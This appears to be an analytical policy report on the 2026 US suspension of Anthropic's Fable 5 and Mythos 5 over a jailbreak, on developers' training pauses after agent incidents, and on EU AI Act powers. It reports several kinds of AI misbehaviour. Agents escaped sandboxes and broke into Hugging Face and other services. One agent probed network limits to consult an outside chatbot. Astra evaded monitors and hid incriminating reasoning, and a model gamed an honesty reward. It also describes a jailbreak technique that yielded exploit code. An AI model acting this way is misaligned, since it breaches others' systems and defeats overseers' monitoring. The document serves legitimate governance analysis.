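Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work under the Project Glasswing programme. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) is the company's fullest account of what followed.

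Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had already spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards. A person close to Anthropic also said that the government had approved the release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, but only Anthropic's side has made that claim. Any such approval would have been informal, because an executive order of 2 June had just set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece against the shutdown, points out that the White House had disclaimed mandatory licensing.

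Within days of the release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had found a jailbreak, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, though this comes from a third-hand account in News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026).

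It is unclear whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the flaw before the order. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. CNAS also reports that the order followed when Anthropic did not immediately do both. Anthropic mentions no such request in either of its public accounts. Dawn's source close to the company seems to date the administration's first contact to the Friday of the order, which would have left Anthropic a few hours at most.

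The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time that Friday. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. Its older models stayed available.

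### What the jailbreak showed

The disagreement was about whether Fable 5's safeguards kept ordinary users from using the underlying model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Nobody disputed that ability, and Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The government's finding therefore concerned the safeguards and did not depend on whether the model had crossed a capability threshold.

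Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look harmful. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something that is blocked only because of this margin. A more serious one gets a specific kind of harmful help from the model, and a universal jailbreak gets its help with a whole class of harmful tasks.

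Anthropic puts the Amazon technique in the minor group. It says the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The company then gave the same work to weaker models. It says many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit demonstration could produce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

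If these results are right, other models would have given an attacker everything that Fable 5's answers did. But the results don't show how far the technique could go. Someone who can get Fable 5 to analyse easy flaws might use the same approach on hard ones, where its underlying model is much better than GPT-5.5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it was judging its own product, and it also chose the comparison models and ran the tests.

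More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter on 14 June. According to *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, by keepingpacenews, they wrote that other widely available models had similar abilities and that restricting Fable 5 would weaken defenders while doing little to hinder attackers. The signatories, who included people from Nvidia and Adobe, signed two days after the shutdown, when few of them can have seen the Amazon report, so their letter is expert opinion rather than a second test.

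Four days before the order, a testing lead at the UK institute said the team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, according to News Anyway, which cites SiliconANGLE. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had found one yet. Both statements can be true. Officials may have decided not to wait for the British team to succeed, but none has said publicly that this was the reason.

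### The government's case

Unlike Anthropic, the administration published no technical account. According to Dawn, Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He did not say how, or what they would use them for. Anthropic says that officials at first gave it only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak, and that it worked out for itself which report had prompted the order.

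Sacks made the strongest public accusation. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated it, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. His account is hard to reconcile with a few minor flaws that eight other models could handle. Perhaps Sacks exaggerated, or perhaps officials were thinking of what the technique might produce next, while Anthropic tested only what it had already produced.

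A jailbreak of Fable 5 also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had fewer restrictions. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports a separate concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern fits Lutnick's worry about foreign military intelligence better than the jailbreak does. The government may therefore have had two complaints, one about Fable 5's safeguards and one about Mythos 5's customers. Anthropic's tests on weaker models address only the first.

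Others suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. But Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure. Later that month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government treated the two companies alike.

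### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies on a list attached to his letter, and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

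Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, thus came back first. This makes sense because the government could vet each organisation on a list of 100. It could not vet millions of members of the public, so for Fable 5 it had to rely on the model's safeguards.

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier for Fable 5, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. When the technique does get through, Anthropic says, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

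The 99% figure comes from Anthropic and covers only this technique. The company also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this account is fair, the department's own testers thought well even of the safeguards that had prompted the order. But strong safeguards can still have a weakness, and CAISI's general praise doesn't show how it rated this one.

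Independent evidence came a month later from the research organisation FAR.AI, which measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but that breaking either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300. This supports Anthropic's claims about Fable 5 after its return, but it can't show how the original version would have done. It also doesn't prove that the government restricted the wrong model, since jailbreaking a weaker model may do less damage.

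Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after what he called an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to the approved US organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed the other Glasswing partners.

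Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed, as conditions of the release, to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Changed circumstances could mean almost anything, and the threat has no end date. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests that the risk of another shutdown could hinder Anthropic's planned stock market listing.

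### Measuring how bad a jailbreak is

The two sides had no shared standard for judging the jailbreak. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic acknowledged that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on one. It began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and proposed four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
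| Breadth of capability gain | It works for one narrow task | It works for many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low for capability gain and breadth. It might score higher on the other two criteria, because asking a model to fix flaws in code takes little skill and Anthropic publicly described the approach on the day of the order. The overall rating would therefore depend on how the scale combines the four scores.

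Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The framework has four components, and capability gain is the decisive one. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December.

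If capability gain decides the severity rating, the Amazon technique was minor by Anthropic's account and serious by Sacks's. A shared scale would have made it clear that the capability gain needed testing, but someone would still have had to test it. A rating also doesn't determine what should happen to the model. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It doesn't say when it would take a model offline.

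AI companies are also writing the scale that governments may use to judge their products. They know the most about jailbreaks, but they all lose money when a model goes offline, so a government would be wise to check the scoring rules before relying on them.

### Does export law cover a model on a server?

Lutnick used the Export Administration Regulations, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. Under these rules, BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

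According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited two provisions. The first is a rule on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

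The law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" rule fits employees who work directly with a model's weights, but it fits customers much less well because they exchange text with Anthropic's servers without receiving the weights.

The Harvard essay argues that access of this kind is probably not an export. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could answer that customers can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay responds that people can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the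 deemed export rule excludes finished programs. It adds that the military-intelligence rule concerns certain countries, whereas Lutnick's order covered nearly all foreigners worldwide.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority "facially plausible". The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helps a foreign user build a cyber weapon might qualify, and the user does receive it. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole without identifying particular outputs.

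Even on Rozenshtein's view, the department could justify banning all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards were failing to stop dangerous answers, which is disputed. He also points out that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend export law to remote use of controlled technology. Legislators would have had little reason to pass the bill if they thought the law already covered such use.

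On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that had built its litigation software on Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside (The Next Web, 2026). Among other things, it argued that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). News Anyway reports that Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company that falls behind in such a fast-moving field can't catch up later. Legion dropped the case once the controls were lifted, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, so the court never ruled on its arguments.

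On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what technical evaluations the order was based on, whether other models had the same ability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. They requested a reply by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5.

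In November BIS issued a rule on remote access, but for hardware. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a significant policy shift, because BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside the export rules.

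The rule doesn't settle whether using Fable 5 from abroad counts as an export, but it suggests that BIS now takes a wider view of its powers than its older advice implied. That may make another order like June's more likely. BIS can also impose the chip controls by informing an individual company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But this time it has published the general criteria, and anyone can comment on them until 19 January 2027.

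### The order beside a provisional suspension

Much like a provisional suspension, the June order stopped an activity before anyone had settled the dispute about the evidence, but the procedures around it were very different.

| | Provisional suspension, 2027 Code | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review | The organisation checks for exemptions and obvious errors | No published review of the jailbreak report |
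| Reasons given | The notice sets out the finding and the possible violation | A military-intelligence risk, without an explanation |
| Access to evidence | Laboratory results with the notice, the full record on request | Verbal at first, according to Anthropic, then a joint review of the report |
| Second test | B sample, if the athlete asks | CAISI tested the safeguards, according to Anthropic |
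| Hearing | Application to the organisation or a panel, then appeal to CAS | Talks with the department that issued the order |
| Standard for lifting | A list of grounds, with "likely" defined | None stated in advance |
| Time limit | No fixed maximum | No fixed maximum; lifted after 18 days |
| Graded relief | None; the athlete is suspended or free to compete | Approved users of Mythos 5 first, everyone else later |

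Urgency can justify acting before a hearing. Attackers can use a jailbreak the day they learn of it, so a government that waits for a tribunal may act too late. Mandatory suspensions in sport also start with the notice, before any hearing. But urgency doesn't explain why Anthropic had to work out the accusation for itself, since officials could have sent the Amazon report with the letter without delaying the order.

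The lack of an independent decision-maker mattered more. Anthropic could get its models back only by satisfying the department that had restricted them, and the department obtained promises about future models as part of the settlement. An athlete who gets a suspension lifted doesn't have to give the organisation anything in return. In such a negotiation, a developer with a good technical case may still make concessions because each day offline is so expensive.

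The talks were at least quick, and Anthropic got the order lifted in 18 days. Iga Swiatek needed 22 to get her suspension lifted. Like her, Anthropic had resources that others lack. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and Lutnick himself held regular calls with it. A small developer whose model had the same jailbreak might have waited much longer for a meeting.

The subject of the dispute also made it easier to end. Anthropic could add a classifier, and the government could accept it, without either side admitting it had been wrong about the Amazon report. If the government had instead found that a model was too capable to release with any existing safeguards, no quick patch would have been available. The two sides would have had to agree on how to measure the ability, so a dispute over a capability threshold would probably last longer than the 18 days this one did.

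In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that the process used for this order met none of those conditions.

The order comes closest to sport's approach on graded relief, though the partial permission took two weeks to arrive. A narrower measure might have worked from the first day. Anthropic could have sent all of Fable 5's cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 until it had a better classifier, and kept Fable 5 running for everything else. But export law distinguishes users by nationality, which Anthropic couldn't check, rather than by what they ask a model to do, so an order issued over a risk from foreign hackers could also cut off an American using the model to write a novel.

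## Pauses that AI developers impose on themselves

Developers have also restricted their own models without being ordered to. In some cases, a developer could not tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and acted as though it had. In others, including the main training pauses of 2026, developers stepped in after AI agents had broken into computer systems or reached the internet without permission.

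### Classifying a model as a precaution

Precautionary classification means that a developer applies the safeguards of a higher threshold because it can't rule out that the model has crossed that threshold. Doubt is therefore enough to restrict a model, whereas an athlete with an atypical finding can usually keep competing. The restrictions are usually milder than a suspension, however, because the developer can still release the model with extra safeguards.

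Anthropic first did this in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Its policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and it had released all its earlier models under ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic said it could not clearly rule this out for Opus 4, as it had for every earlier model, but it had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

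Anthropic released Opus 4 anyway, with classifiers that blocked a narrow range of weapons-related requests and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. It said it might relax these measures if further testing showed that the model didn't need them. As far as is publicly known, it never announced a final conclusion for Opus 4. It released its next leading models under ASL-3 too, so the question soon made little practical difference.

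OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical, and a model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but treated it as High. The company trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and monitored its use for signs of weapons work.

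Nobody has publicly settled that question either. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), outside testers worked mainly on the safeguards. The British and American government institutes looked for ways around the protections against biological misuse. The American institute, CAISI, also found two security flaws in the agent. It combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and, in about half of its attempts, took control of the computer systems the agent was using. These tests show whether the safeguards hold, but not how much a novice could learn from the model without them.

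By December 2025, OpenAI was planning for every new model as though it would reach the High level in cybersecurity, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. This default is cautious, but if every new model gets the same treatment, outsiders can't tell from the rating which models are unusually dangerous. The developer also has less reason to pay for tests that would show whether a model actually reaches that level.

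### Astra and the Critical threshold

The doubt about Astra, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra, concerned a higher level and lasted less than a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

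OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company told the White House that it would delay the release, and a White House official said it had done so voluntarily.

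Much of OpenAI's computing power stayed in use during the pause on internal work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of AI chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by about 59% the following week. The number assigned to other models rose by about 17%, offsetting most of the fall. The figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

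On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected some of those flaws were in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

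An athlete stays suspended when the B sample confirms a doping finding, but OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming its suspicion about the model. This is consistent with its framework, which allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI therefore had to judge the safeguards as well as Astra's ability, and it made both judgments itself.

Its evidence on the safeguards was mixed. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. It failed to refuse about one in twelve, though further filters could still block those, and OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

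However, monitoring had become harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol, and judged the safeguards as a whole sufficient. An independent reviewer might have agreed, or might have wanted the monitoring problem solved first.

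### The training pauses of 2026

All the pauses in this table halted training, and some also covered testing and internal use. They affected reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model attempts tasks in prepared settings, called environments, and receives rewards for doing well.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Safer research systems and wider monitoring |
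| OpenAI, largest run | The same attack, and early evidence about Astra | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements, and more evidence that models behave as intended |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, by its own count | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further attack tests |
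| Anthropic, summer | Claude models' unauthorised access to real systems during security tests | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | A new monitor, and a manual review of some environments |

Each pause followed an incident rather than a disputed threshold finding. The evidence about Astra contributed to the hold on OpenAI's largest run, but OpenAI had produced that evidence itself and nobody disputed it. The pauses therefore show what developers do when they agree that something went wrong. They are weaker evidence of what a developer would do if it disagreed with an outside evaluator's finding.

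#### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also got into four other services. Astra was not involved. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its own research systems, and it shut down a service it used for training.

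OpenAI then decided case by case which work could restart. It fairly quickly restored a limited way of running code, but kept reinforcement learning paused for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. If those two weeks began with the shutdown, they ended by early August. OpenAI made the pause public on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

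OpenAI kept the largest run on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. It restarted the run on 28 August, more than five weeks after the July shutdown, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

#### The September pause and how it ended

On 20 September an agent in training was looking for obscure information without internet access. When its searches failed, it began probing the network restrictions. It found a way to reach a public chatbot, tested it with a simple question about France, and then sent it 18 requests for help with the task. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic shut-off failed and that staff stopped the run manually two and a half hours after the alert.

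OpenAI first stopped that run and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause became public on Friday 25 September. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) links the pause to incidents on federal websites, which OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier, but OpenAI's own explanation refers to the chatbot incident.

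OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company says the pause lasted "11 days", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI counts from 20 September, when it stopped the first run, so the wider pause may have been shorter.

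OpenAI used the pause to test its defences with teams of AI agents. The agents escaped from closed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. OpenAI fixed the flaws and will now keep its most capable models off the internet during training until it considers its safeguards adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

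The fixes' effectiveness is harder to judge. The day before OpenAI's announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described flaws they had found in its internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

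#### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic's pause followed several incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reported three on 30 July, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. In the three that Anthropic reported, an outside tester had mistakenly left the internet connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company stopped afterwards.

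It suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own, and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. During the pause it built a classifier that detects and blocks attempts to escape from a test environment and alerts a person. It then adapted the classifier for training, taking care not to teach models to evade it. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or an improved classifier.

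On 19 August, the day after OpenAI announced its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might call for a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause, which Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. Anthropic may have meant that it had no reason to pause as extensively as OpenAI did. Outsiders could not judge this on 19 August because the company had not yet said what it had paused.

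### How this differs from an athlete's voluntary suspension

Unlike an athlete who accepts a provisional suspension, a developer that pauses earns no credit towards a later penalty. The developer also chooses what to stop, while the athlete can't compete at all. OpenAI moved computing power to other models, and both companies kept selling their existing models.

No independent panel reviews a developer's decision to resume, whereas one would hear an athlete's case. OpenAI itself decided that its conditions for ending the September pause had been met, and waited three weeks to tell the public. Anthropic planned for METR to review its incidents independently, but restarted most of the paused training before that review was complete.

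Outside reviewers also depend on the developer for access. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September about reports, which OpenAI may dispute, that it had restricted independent auditing of the summer's failures. He also complained that Astra was harder to audit than earlier models, which fits OpenAI's own finding that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

A developer can also rewrite the rules it applies to itself. WADA consults on changes to the Code over several drafts and sets a date for them to take effect. OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework in August while using it to decide what to do about Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The revision may well make the rules stricter, since OpenAI wants it to cover more of the training process, but a company with this power could also loosen its rules in the middle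 of a case.

Anthropic had promised to stop training more powerful models if their abilities outgrew its safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause in this way if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a serious argument for the change. If one careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the most capable models may soon come from companies that take fewer precautions, and the pause will have made nobody safer. But a promise to pause matters most when it is hardest to keep, which is when a rival is close behind. The new policy leaves Anthropic free to continue in that situation, whereas an athlete can't have a suspension lifted because other runners are still racing.

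Anthropic still paused some training in the summer, while OpenAI was competing closely with it. So a developer might pause even if it hasn't promised to, at least for a few weeks and for part of its work. The February change matters more for a long halt to a whole training run, which would be far more expensive.

### The developers' case for deciding themselves

The best argument for letting developers impose their own pauses is that they can act quickly. A developer can stop a training run as soon as its staff see something alarming, whereas an outside authority would first have to learn of the problem, understand it and establish that it had the power to act. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra one night and announced restrictions the next day. In sport, weeks can pass between the collection of an athlete's sample and the suspension.

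The September incident shows that developers can also be slow. In August, OpenAI said that its staff had 30 minutes after a top-priority alert to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. If the September alert was of that kind, they took two hours too long. An outside authority would probably not have been faster, but it could have set the time limit and checked afterwards why staff missed it.

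Developers also know their own systems best, so they can stop the dangerous part and leave the rest running. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer in its code and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. It discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy. In April, it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. An outside regulator would have struggled to notice either problem. The June order against Fable 5 was much less targeted than either of Anthropic's measures.

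But even developers can miss problems in their own models. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways the usual tests had not caught. Anthropic later said its checks before release had given no sign of misbehaviour as severe as the summer's incidents. In both cases the developer learned of the problem only once the model was in use, so a pause that depends on the developer's own tests may come too late.

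A developer that pauses voluntarily can also be more open about a problem, because it doesn't have to defend itself against an accusation. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra before anyone else had raised them. If every announcement like this led to a compulsory pause of unknown length, developers would have a reason to test less or to describe the results more cautiously. Athletes don't have that choice, because a laboratory reports their results to the anti-doping organisation.

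Neither company argues that decisions by individual developers are enough. Leaders and staff at the major developers have signed a letter calling for coordination on the pace of development, and Anthropic says a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for this should exist as soon as possible. A company that pauses alone bears all the disadvantages of the delay, and its rivals cannot check that it has stopped.

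## Provisional powers in EU law and in treaty proposals

A law can impose the same rules on every developer in a market, including those that would never pause voluntarily. The EU's AI Act does this for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, and for AI systems, the products that companies build with them. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the models and national authorities supervise most other systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models since 2 August 2026.

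Four procedures could apply when a provider, meaning a company that puts a model or system on the market, disputes a finding about it.

| Procedure | Trigger | Evidence needed | Right to be heard | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a model as a systemic risk | Training compute above a fixed level | None beyond the compute figure; the provider has to rebut the presumption | Written arguments, sent with the notification | Two weeks to notify; none for the Commission's answer |
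| Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | A breach of duties, or concern after an evaluation | "Serious and substantiated concern" for mitigation; no separate standard for the rest | Normally at least 10 working days | None |
| Interim measures against a model | Urgent risk of serious damage | An apparent infringement | Afterwards, if the matter is too urgent | None |
| National provisional measures against an AI system | The company hasn't corrected a breach in time | An evaluation that finds a breach | Normally at least 10 working days | At most 15 working days to correct; three months for objections |

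### Contesting a classification

The Act places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Like the class of a prohibited substance in anti-doping, training compute is a proxy that an authority can establish before anyone has determined whether the model poses such a risk.

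The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 52*, the provider can argue at the same time that its model is an exception because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject the argument if the provider doesn't substantiate it.

No clause suspends the extra duties while the Commission considers the argument. The better reading is that they apply throughout, because Article 51 classifies the model as soon as it meets the condition. Under Article 52, a model "shall be considered" a systemic risk after a rejection, which a provider might take to imply that it wasn't one before. But that reading would let a provider postpone the duties with a weak argument, since the Commission has no deadline for answering.

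The duties are fairly mild. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must also test for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The provider can keep selling the model while it disputes the classification. A mistaken classification therefore leaves it with some extra compliance work, which is less serious than missing part of a season, as an athlete does under a mistaken provisional suspension.

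The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute level, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. That wait would be hard to defend if the designation took the model off the market.

### From an evaluation to a recall

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or when it can't tell from the provider's documents whether the provider has complied with the Act. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model.

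The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a set of procedural rules from July 2026, lets evaluators get as much access as the provider's own employees, including to the weights. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This stops the provider from learning the test questions, but it also prevents the provider from checking the evaluation for mistakes until the Commission discloses the evidence.

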